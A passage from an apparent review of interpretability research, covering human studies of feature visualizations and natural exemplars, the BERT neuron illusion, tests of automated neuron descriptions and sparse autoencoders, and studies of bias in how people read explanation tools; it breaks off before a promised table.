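MACO can only approximate perfectly regular stripes, because they concentrate almost all their strength in a few waves and its fixed magnitudes do not allow this. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes need frequencies unlike those of photographs, for example to reveal a misleading cue that the network relies on.

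### The MACO user study

Fel and colleagues adapted the 2021 occlusion task, in which participants choose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activates a unit more. In September 2023 they recruited 191 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw images made with Olah's method, one saw MACO images with a transparency mask, one saw MACO images without the mask, and a control group saw no visualizations.

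The units came from the output layers of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They represented 19 categories, including peacock, hot dog and obelisk. Each participant judged every category in all three networks, for a total of 57 trials, and never saw the same photograph twice.

In the original task, one of the two squares covered the part of the photograph that mattered least to the unit. With category units, that part was often the background, so people could simply choose the copy in which the main object was visible. In a pilot with 42 people, even those who saw no visualizations were right 83 percent of the time. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved this square onto another object or another part of the same object.

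This made the task a better test of what people learn from the visualizations. It was still easier than the 2021 task in one respect, because each unit stood for a named category, while units inside a network often respond to things that have no name. A participant who recognized a peacock in the visualization could look for the copy that showed more of the peacock.

Fel and colleagues plot the accuracy for each method and network but report the differences between groups as log odds. The table converts the log odds into odds and then percentages, assuming for illustration that the control group was right 60 percent of the time, as it was in 2021.

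| Visualizations | Odds of a correct answer, relative to the control group | Accuracy if the control group scored 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Olah's method | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 2.5 | 79% |

Both MACO groups did significantly better than the control group and the group that saw Olah's images. Fel and colleagues conclude that Olah's method does not help people understand deeper networks, because its group did not differ significantly from the control group. But the estimated benefit of Olah's images is close to the 2021 estimate, when accuracies of 68 and 60 percent gave an odds ratio of about 1.4, so the older images may well help a little in both tasks.

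Before the analysis, Fel and colleagues excluded 17 participants who scored significantly below chance, meaning about 21 or fewer correct answers in 57 trials. If all 191 participants had guessed on every trial, only about six would have scored that low, so many of the 17 probably chose the wrong copy systematically. They may have misunderstood the question, but a participant with consistently wrong ideas about the visualizations would also score below chance. A study of misreading would need to include that participant's answers.

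People found the vision transformer hardest. Their odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 and 1.4 times as high for VGG16. These figures combine all four groups, including the people who saw no visualizations, and the position of one square depended on the network, so the covered photographs may explain part of the difference. Fel and colleagues also tested a statistical model that let the benefit of each method vary between networks, but it fitted no better once they allowed for its extra complexity.

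No group saw natural exemplars, so the study leaves open whether MACO images are as helpful as photographs.

### Nine networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended Borowski and colleagues' task, in which participants choose between two different photographs, to nine networks. These ranged from GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) to ConvNeXt-B, which has 13 times as many parameters, and included two vision transformers and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples.

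More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, of which 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit. As in the earlier experiments, they saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images, which were either all photographs or all synthetic.

Making comparable synthetic images for so many networks was difficult because researchers had tuned Olah's method mostly for GoogLeNet, and the same settings worked poorly on other networks. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues searched for the strongest diversity term that still let the images activate the unit at least as much as any photograph did. They found no method they trusted for vision transformers. The existing one added so much noise that it amounted to a random search, so they tested the two transformers only with photographs.

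People were right about 80 percent of the time for every network when they saw natural exemplars, and they did worse with synthetic images in all seven networks that allowed a comparison. The weakness Borowski and colleagues had found was therefore not limited to Inception-V1.

The network trained to resist adversarial examples came closest to an exception. Its synthetic images helped people significantly more than the ordinary ResNet-50's did, which we would expect if sensitivity to fine, meaningless patterns is part of what makes such images hard to read. Natural exemplars still helped far more than its synthetic images.

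The experiment did not include MACO. It showed that photographs help more than images made with Olah's method, and Fel and colleagues showed the same for MACO images. These two results don't show whether photographs or MACO images help more.

### Photographs with less extreme activations

In the trials described so far, the query photographs were among those in ImageNet's training set that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on pictures paired with text. They first drew the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile. Its activation was still very high, since only about 12,800 of the 1.28 million training photographs activated the unit more.

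Even this small change sharply reduced accuracy with natural exemplars and brought it close to chance with synthetic images. Photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles made the task even harder for people who saw natural exemplars. The researchers did not test synthetic images at those levels because accuracy was already so low.

The problem with the two invented fur units also occurs here in practice. The reference images come from the extreme end of the unit's range, so people have to guess how it behaves elsewhere.

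A unit may respond to something different at lower activations, which would make the references irrelevant to the query. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had one smooth peak, with no separate peak at high activations that might indicate a second kind of behavior. This makes the possibility less likely but does not rule it out, because a polysemantic unit could respond to dogs and cars at overlapping strengths and still produce a single peak.

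Units that people understood well in the easy trials were not necessarily easy to understand in harder ones. Researchers who check a description only on extreme photographs may therefore be wrong about which units they understand.

### Correct answers by elimination

Even the scores from the easy trials overstate what people learn from the strongly activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced those references with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. Participants were still right in 60.0 percent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They could still reject the query that resembled the weakly activating references.

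Colin and colleagues argue that accounting for the baselines reverses a ranking from 2023. People had scored 83 percent for ResNet-50, 23 points above its baseline, and 80 percent for the transformer, about 26 points above its baseline. The reversal depends on measuring improvement in points. People could have improved on the baseline by at most 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46 for the transformer, so they achieved about 57 percent of the possible improvement for both.

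The control experiment used only photographs, so it does not establish how often people succeed by elimination with synthetic images.

### A score that replaces the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000, according to the 2023 study. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) therefore replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images are. The paper used natural exemplars because people had consistently done worse with feature visualizations.

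Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this approach into the Machine Interpretability Score. They use DreamSim, a similarity measure trained to match human judgments. For each query photograph q, the program calculates

d(q) = average similarity to the high-activation references − average similarity to the low-activation references

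It then estimates the probability that a person will choose correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × [d(correct photograph) − d(wrong photograph)]))

Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.50 to the high references and 0.30 to the low ones, so d is 0.20. The wrong one has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, so d is −0.05. If α is 10, a value invented for this example, p is about 0.92. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such trials. The researchers set α, the only adjustable constant, using 5 percent of the units that people had judged in 2023.

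The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across units. Because only about 30 people had judged each unit, chance variation would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The correlation was 0.98 across network averages.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested predictions made in advance. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, excluding units people had already judged. The highest-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 new participants judged these units, their accuracy was close to the predictions.

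The researchers then used natural exemplars to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They found that networks with better classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable units. An appendix applies the score to other kinds of reference image, including feature visualizations, but the researchers caution that these may need different settings.

The most interesting result for the question of bias is that the score works so well just by comparing pictures, without anything like a belief that the unit is a "dog detector" or a "fur detector". This supports the earlier suspicion that people can do the task by judging similarity alone.

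The score also omits most of the information we would want about human error. Suppose half the participants expect dogs, the other half expect fur, and each half makes different mistakes. Their combined accuracy could equal that of a group who were all unsure, and the score would fit both groups equally well. A bias that lowered accuracy by the same amount for every unit would not affect the correlation, because a correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

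The public dataset of human responses from 2023 includes each person's choice, confidence and response time, so researchers could look for units about which many people were confidently wrong. They would still have to explain these errors, because the participants never wrote down what they thought the unit detected.

### Ratings and descriptions of VITAL images

Most of the evidence on VITAL, the 2025 method that matches a network's responses to those produced by photographs, concerns how recognizable its images are. Görgün and colleagues gave 58 participants three tasks:

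- **Rating against a word:** participants saw a category name and rated from 1 to 5 how well an image reflected it.
- **Rating against photographs:** they saw crops that strongly activated a unit inside the network and rated how well its visualization matched them.
- **Describing:** they saw only a category image and described it in a word or short phrase.

VITAL did best in all three. In the description task, a language program measured how close each answer was to the category name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. Its less successful images also did fairly well, with a similarity of about 0.5 at the fifth percentile, compared with 0.25 for the others.

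Görgün and colleagues point out that the first task has the largest implicit bias, because participants see a word naming what the image is supposed to show. Someone who reads "Persian cat" may find a cat in an image that would otherwise have meant nothing to them. Every method benefited from this hint, so the ranking may still be right, but a high rating does not show that people would recognize the cat without being told. To test the effect of expectation, the researchers could show half the participants a wrong but related word, such as "fur coat", and measure how much lower their ratings were.

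Another reason the second task favors VITAL is that the method derives its images from crops like the ones participants compared them with. A high rating shows that the method achieved its aim, but the task could not test whether people learn more from VITAL images or from photographs, because the photographs were the standard of comparison. If the crops shared an irrelevant background, participants might even rate an image higher for reproducing it.

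The description task has neither problem and is closer to how researchers use feature visualizations. However, it tested only category units, whose correct names are known. The 2026 ratings of EnergyDPS covered units without known names but measured only how clear the images were.

Görgün and colleagues also ran a task, based on Fel and colleagues' protocol, in which people chose between options. They report that VITAL performed best there too.

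### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoders

Many researchers no longer interpret individual channels, because these are often polysemantic. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands, and interpret the features instead. They hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept, which would make it easier to describe.

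Colin and colleagues tested such features in six vision transformers and analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine natural exemplars, and heatmaps that marked where the feature was active in them. Some participants predicted where the feature would be active in a new photograph by clicking on that part. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The clicking score is scaled so that 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

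| Network | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The first two networks learned from labeled pictures, and the other four from unlabeled pictures or pictures with accompanying text. People did best with ViT-B, and did better when a feature was active in a small, well-defined area. Because everyone saw the MACO image together with photographs and heatmaps, the results do not show whether the synthetic image helped.

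The confidence ratings are more relevant to misreading. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score and lowest agreement. Colin and colleagues distinguish ambiguous features, for which people disagree and have little confidence, from features that people confidently misinterpret.

To identify confident misinterpretations, the researchers used a program that compares text with pictures to measure how well each description matched crops from the natural exemplars. This can expose a description that has little to do with the photographs. It is less useful when a description fits them for the wrong reason, such as "dog" for a feature that responds to fur, because most of the crops may show dogs. The study also did not vary participants' expectations.

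*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closer to connecting people's errors with their beliefs, although it used only photographs. The study started with 21 participants, who saw five photographs that strongly activated a feature, with scores showing which parts mattered. They first named the concept behind the feature and then predicted activations themselves. Because they gave the name first, researchers can check whether wrong predictions follow from a wrong idea. But the study covered only two features, one for bare branches and one for water, and the researchers removed participants whose explanations for both were missing or very unspecific. This excluded some of the people who had found the images hardest to read.

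## Observations of misleading sets of natural exemplars

In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted a unit's responses better from natural exemplars than from feature visualizations. But the exemplars and query images came from the same dataset and the same extremes of the activation range, so a description true only of those photographs would still have earned a high score. Researchers who tested descriptions on other material, mostly with language models, found that many of the descriptions failed.

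### Three ways a set of exemplars can mislead

When two objects often appear together, it is hard to tell from exemplars which one a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to tennis balls, and 90 percent of the photographs of tennis balls in the dataset also show a dog. Even if dogs have no effect on the unit, nine exemplars have about a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of all showing a dog. A reader who sees nine dogs may reasonably conclude that the unit detects dogs. With 50 exemplars, about five would show a ball without a dog, so a longer list helps unless the dataset has no photographs of balls without dogs.

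Exemplars from the top of the activation range also leave out the pictures that would show that a description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets. In a dataset of six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), the unit responds only to the first three. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit a description, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the unit.

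| Description | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at the three activating pictures can calculate recall but not precision, so "animal" seems as good as "pet". Yet researchers commonly check descriptions by asking people whether the descriptions fit the top examples. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They made the correct description too narrow or too broad and checked whether its score fell. Only five scoring methods passed both tests. Scores based on the top examples alone failed, as did scores based on a mixture of top and random examples.

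The top exemplars of a polysemantic unit can also mislead by showing only one of its meanings. Suppose a unit's activation peaks at 10 for dogs and 8 for cars. If at least nine dog photographs score above 8, the top nine exemplars will all show dogs, although the unit also responds strongly to cars. Polysemantic units appear to be common in language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared online in 2024, reports that 50 randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, inspected by hand, typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Top exemplars sometimes reveal that a unit is polysemantic. Zhou and colleagues show a vision unit whose four most activating photographs have little in common, which should discourage a reader from settling on one description. The risk of misinterpretation is greater when all the exemplars reflect the same meaning.

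### One BERT neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) found that a neuron's top examples can suggest a different meaning in each dataset. BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns a sentence into lists of numbers. Its final layer outputs 768 numbers for a special marker at the start of each sentence, and the researchers treated each position in that list as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and sorted the sentences in each dataset by how strongly they activated a chosen neuron.

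For neuron 221, they report the top sentences from three of the collections:

| Collection | Number of sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They asked what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | 58,645 | They began with a date and described a historical event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character took out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

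Someone who saw only the Quora questions would have had good reason to say that the neuron detects questions about songs. Checking more of Quora's top questions might well have strengthened this belief, much as further even numbers strengthened the wrong guesses in Wason's 2-4-6 task. The description failed when the researchers switched to another collection.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set contained a pattern. A pattern was any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. There were six annotators, apparently the researchers themselves, and two of them judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the sentences had been selected.

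Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, and others contained ten random sentences. A third kind came from a random direction, which combines all 768 numbers with random weights:

activation = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

A single neuron corresponds to a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, so we have no particular reason to expect it to represent a concept.

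| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, and the patterns covered about as many of the ten sentences, an average of 6.9 for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. A convincing pattern was therefore no evidence that a neuron was more meaningful than a random direction. Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

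The samples were small, and a later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that the paper reports no confidence intervals. A standard 95 percent interval is about 61 to 91 percent for the neurons and about 6 to 31 percent for the random sentences. These two clearly differ, but the study could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

The results for random sentences are the most relevant to what readers themselves contribute to the patterns they report. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one annotator reported a pattern. Some of these patterns may have been real, because sentences from the same collection tend to share topics. But in 38 percent of the random sets, one annotator reported a pattern in the ten sentences and the other did not.

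### What produced the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes, one of which is that each collection covers a narrow part of the language. If we treat the 768 numbers for a sentence as its position in space, the four collections occupy largely separate regions, and a simple classifier could identify which collection most sentences came from. A neuron's top sentences therefore come from a different region for each collection. In comparisons of two collections, the activation ranges of their top ten sentences overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other.

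This explains why the patterns differ between collections. The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT places similar sentences near each other. The ten sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to include some close neighbors, which will share a topic or a structure even if the direction has nothing to do with it.

To test this, the researchers compared how close the top sentences were to each other with how close each was to its ten nearest neighbors in the whole collection. They expected the two distributions of distances to overlap more when annotators had found a pattern. The average overlap was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one (p = 0.0004). The difference supports their explanation, but both overlaps are very small on a scale from 0 to 1, so closeness may account for only part of the patterns.

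The third cause is annotator error. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, sometimes several in the same set. The annotators did not all judge the same sets, so the sentences may explain some of the difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that annotators imagined some of the patterns. Their study shows that people differ in how readily they see patterns, but it does not show confirmation bias, because they did not vary what the annotators expected.

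A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top-ten lists. In the Quora collection, the 1 percent of sentences farthest from the others accounted for 48 percent of all top-ten places. But removing them, or even the farthest 10 percent, did not eliminate the illusion.

Some directions do have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether individual words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 percent of pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance. The words that showed this pattern most often were ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "are", and a reader looking at ten questions about songs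 would be unlikely to notice a steady change in how often "can" appears.

The study examined one model, mainly its final layer, and looked only informally at two earlier layers. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested searching for the same illusion in images. Most experiments on how people interpret vision networks took both exemplars and test photographs from ImageNet, so they could not have detected the illusion.

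### Descriptions tested beyond the top examples

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined neuron descriptions written by GPT-4. In an earlier project, Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a smaller language model. They then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from its description, and scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent.

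The researchers built two sets of test sentences for each description. For one set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. For the other, the researchers searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fitted the description. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent valid.

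On average, the neurons activated for 64 percent of the words that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50 percent of the words that activated the neurons (recall). One neuron described as detecting "days of the week" did not respond to Thursday in one sentence but did respond in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, so a description could be right about a neuron's strongest responses and still score poorly.

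The original scores were high because the scoring used only ten texts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of this is about 0.5 percent. The description would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though half of its predictions are wrong.

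Another experiment tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a group of neurons represents the year, giving those neurons the values they have for "2000" should change the answer to "2001". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.

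*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) used crowdworkers to check automatically generated descriptions of units in vision networks. The crowdworkers judged whether the thing named in a description appeared in pictures from across the dataset, including pictures that hardly activated the unit. The best descriptions overall came from a method that gives each unit several weighted concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This method did better than recent ones in which language models write the descriptions, largely from highly activating pictures.

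The study also shows why researchers tend to check only the top examples. Paying three people to check every picture against a single description would cost about $600, and the workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a lizard, a worker will correctly report about 9 lizards and wrongly report about 129. The researchers cut the cost by a factor of about 150 by mostly showing workers pictures that were likely to be informative and correcting statistically for their errors.

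### Convincing features in random networks

People or programs may find meaning in a unit that the network did not learn in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the random models and of the trained ones.

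A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, produced the scores without human readers. It described 100 features from each autoencoder using texts that activated them, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored noticeably worse in the smallest models. When the researchers replaced the input words with fresh random noise each time, the scores fell almost to chance, so the method does not give high scores to everything.

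The descriptions of features from random models may still be correct. Even a random network gives a word such as "Tuesday" different activations from other words, and an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A reader can correctly say that such a feature responds to "Tuesday" even though the random network has learned nothing about days. By contrast, the description of neuron 221 in BERT was wrong outside one collection.

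Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction was random and stayed fixed during training. An automated method again scored interpretability, giving features from the partly random autoencoders 0.87 and those from fully trained ones 0.90.

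In a second experiment, the researchers created artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. Three of four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 percent of the features in the more realistic version of the test, although they reproduced the activations fairly well. The fourth found 43 percent. These results show that a feature whose top examples are easy to describe may not be something the network learned. Autoencoders may still find some real features in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim otherwise.

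### Choosing between synthetic images and exemplars

Natural exemplars are better than feature visualizations for predicting how a unit will respond to photographs like those in the dataset. They are less reliable for identifying which part of a photograph matters or predicting how the unit will respond to a different kind of picture. A feature visualization of the tennis ball unit may leave out the dog, and it usually depends less on which photographs the dataset contains.

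Neither kind of image shows whether "animal" is too broad a description, because both come from the top of the unit's activation range. For a polysemantic unit, the two kinds may suggest different descriptions. Zhou and colleagues also found that three synthesis methods produced very different images for the unit with four dissimilar photographs. Such differences are a sign that one description may not be enough.

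Researchers have not found that showing both kinds of image improves accuracy. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants did no better with both kinds than with either alone. Colin and colleagues always showed both, so their study does not test whether the combination helps.

A reader could test a description of the tennis ball unit with a picture of a ball on an empty court and one of a dog without a ball. Exemplars from a second dataset could show whether the description holds only in the first dataset. Researchers can also mix in exemplars for random directions without telling readers which are which. If readers find patterns for random directions as often as for real units, then finding a pattern for a real unit is weak evidence that the unit is special.

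## Studies of confirmation bias with other explanation tools

The annotators who reported patterns in random sentences may have been biased, or they may have had a broad idea of what counts as a pattern. Only an experiment that starts from people's beliefs could distinguish between these possibilities. Literature searches have found no such experiment with feature visualizations. The nearest evidence comes from studies of tools that explain a network's individual decisions, but most of those studies don't start from people's beliefs either.

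### What would demonstrate the bias

To test for confirmation bias, an experimenter first has to establish what a reader believes before they see the evidence, either by asking or by inducing the belief. The reader then needs equal access to supporting and opposing evidence of equal strength. Finally, the experimenter has to measure whether the reader favors the supporting evidence, for example by giving it more weight or remembering it better.

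The lean can be written as a weight, w, in the rule for updating a belief:

log odds after = log odds before + w × log(likelihood ratio)

An even-handed reader has a w of 1 for all evidence. A reader who is slow to change their mind about anything has a w below 1 for both supporting and opposing evidence. A reader with confirmation bias has a higher w for supporting evidence than for opposing evidence.

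Suppose a reader is 60 percent confident that a unit detects dogs rather than fur. One image is three times as probable if the unit detects dogs, and another is three times as probable if it detects fur. If she weighs them fairly, the first image alone raises her confidence to 82 percent and the second alone lowers it to 33 percent. If she gives the second image half its proper weight, her confidence falls only to 46 percent. An experimenter who compared percentage-point changes would wrongly conclude that the fair reader favored the opposing evidence, because her confidence rises by 22 points but falls by 27.

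Low accuracy would not meet this standard, and neither would confidence ratings like those Borowski and colleagues collected, because a reader can be wrong, and even confident in the wrong answer, without having an earlier belief to defend.

Trust is harder to interpret, because people can reasonably give better ratings to explanations that agree with them. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure of something and consults a tool that has a 50 percent chance of being perfectly reliable and otherwise answers at random. If the tool agrees with him, he should now think it is 62 percent likely to be reliable, and if it disagrees, 29 percent. Yet both answers are equally strong evidence about his belief, with a likelihood ratio of 3 for or against it.

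People may also rely on a computer's output without checking it because it comes from a computer. Psychologists call this automation bias. Unlike confirmation bias, it predicts that people will accept the output even when it contradicts what they believe.

### Accepting explanations of wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how people use four tools that explain why a network put a photograph in a certain category. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the areas that counted toward the category. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to patches from training pictures. The project included 19 studies with 50 crowdworkers each, 950 people in all. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2022.

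In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the category names and used many photographs of bird species, which most people cannot tell apart, so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

| Photographs and tool | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
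|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet, GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, people believed about 60 percent of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but they recorded no earlier belief, and a person who cannot tell the birds apart and sees no names has hardly any belief to confirm. At most, participants may have expected the computer to be right. If they expected it to be right about 70 percent of the time and learned little from the heatmap, they would have accepted most predictions even without bias. No group judged the predictions without explanations, since it would have had no basis for judging them, so we can't tell from the study how much of the acceptance the explanations caused.

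In a second task, people saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and were asked which was correct. Kim and colleagues expected this comparison to reduce confirmation bias. With GradCAM and birds, people chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4 percent when it was wrong, where guessing would give 25 percent. When asked instead which category the network had chosen, they answered correctly in 53.6 percent of the cases where the network was wrong. The heatmaps evidently helped people somewhat to identify the network's choice, but hardly helped them judge whether it was correct.

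*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE because participants give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities without seeing the activation values that part-prototype networks use. The low scores for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may therefore be partly due to how Kim and colleagues presented the two models.

A review of user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), supports the general finding that heatmaps can make people agree with a network more often, including when it is wrong, without making people more accurate. But explanations don't always increase agreement. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with a computer's advice. They agreed with it 58.9 percent of the time without explanations and 56.6 percent with them, and the difference was not statistically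 significant. Like HIVE, these studies concern trust in a computer, and a person can trust a computer too much without favoring their own beliefs.

### Data scientists who explained away odd results

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (CHI 2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched professionals use two tools that show how much each input contributes to a prediction. One displays the curves inside a GAM, a type of model that adds up a separate effect for each input. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a finished prediction among the inputs.

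Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with 38, the average, which produced a sharp spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the eleven noticed a problem. One who didn't wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

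This looks a lot like a researcher attributing an awkward exemplar to a quirk of the dataset. However, the participant probably had no theory about 38-year-olds before he saw the chart. He seems to have accepted what the tool displayed and then assumed there was a reason for it.

In a survey of 197 data scientists, half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that people did not accept just any chart. But they were about as willing as the others to put the model into use, and few in either group mentioned a suspicion. Some made up stories to explain what they saw. For example, one person looking at a normal chart reasoned that widowed people earn more because they are likely to inherit.

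The manipulation contradicted the model and perhaps common sense, but the researchers did not ask participants what they expected, so they could not compare how much weight participants gave to charts that matched their expectations and charts that contradicted them. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Experience was little protection, however, since its correlation with this confidence was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation.

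### Beliefs recorded before the explanation

In *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) reviewed 37 papers from a collection of 285 that reveal cognitive biases around explainable AI. They conclude that biases can affect how researchers design explanation tools and distort the user studies that evaluate them. The tools also reduce some biases and make others worse.

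In user studies, prior knowledge can pass for understanding. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* criticizes earlier evaluations for ignoring this problem and recommends testing people on models of varying quality. If someone predicts that a good model and a bad one will give the right answer equally often, they are relying on what they know about the world. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar control in a study where 242 people predicted how a network would label photographs of huskies and wolves. The examples were balanced so that the network was wrong half the time, and someone who just named the animal would score no better than chance. This keeps prior knowledge from inflating the score, but it doesn't measure whether people hold on to that knowledge when the evidence contradicts it.

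*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) comes closest to meeting the standard. Its 607 participants played an investment game in which they decided whether to entrust money to a borrower who might not repay it, based on ten characteristics such as patience, gender and agreeableness. They first made ten decisions unaided, which revealed how much weight they gave each characteristic. They then made 20 decisions with a computer's predictions, and about half of the participants also saw colored bars from LIME, a tool that estimates how much each characteristic counted for or against repayment. Finally, they decided again about the original ten borrowers without help. They did not learn the outcomes of their decisions until the experiment was over, so they could not use them to correct their beliefs.

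The table compares four of the characteristics. Changes in weight are measured in percentage points of the probability of investing per standard deviation of the characteristic.

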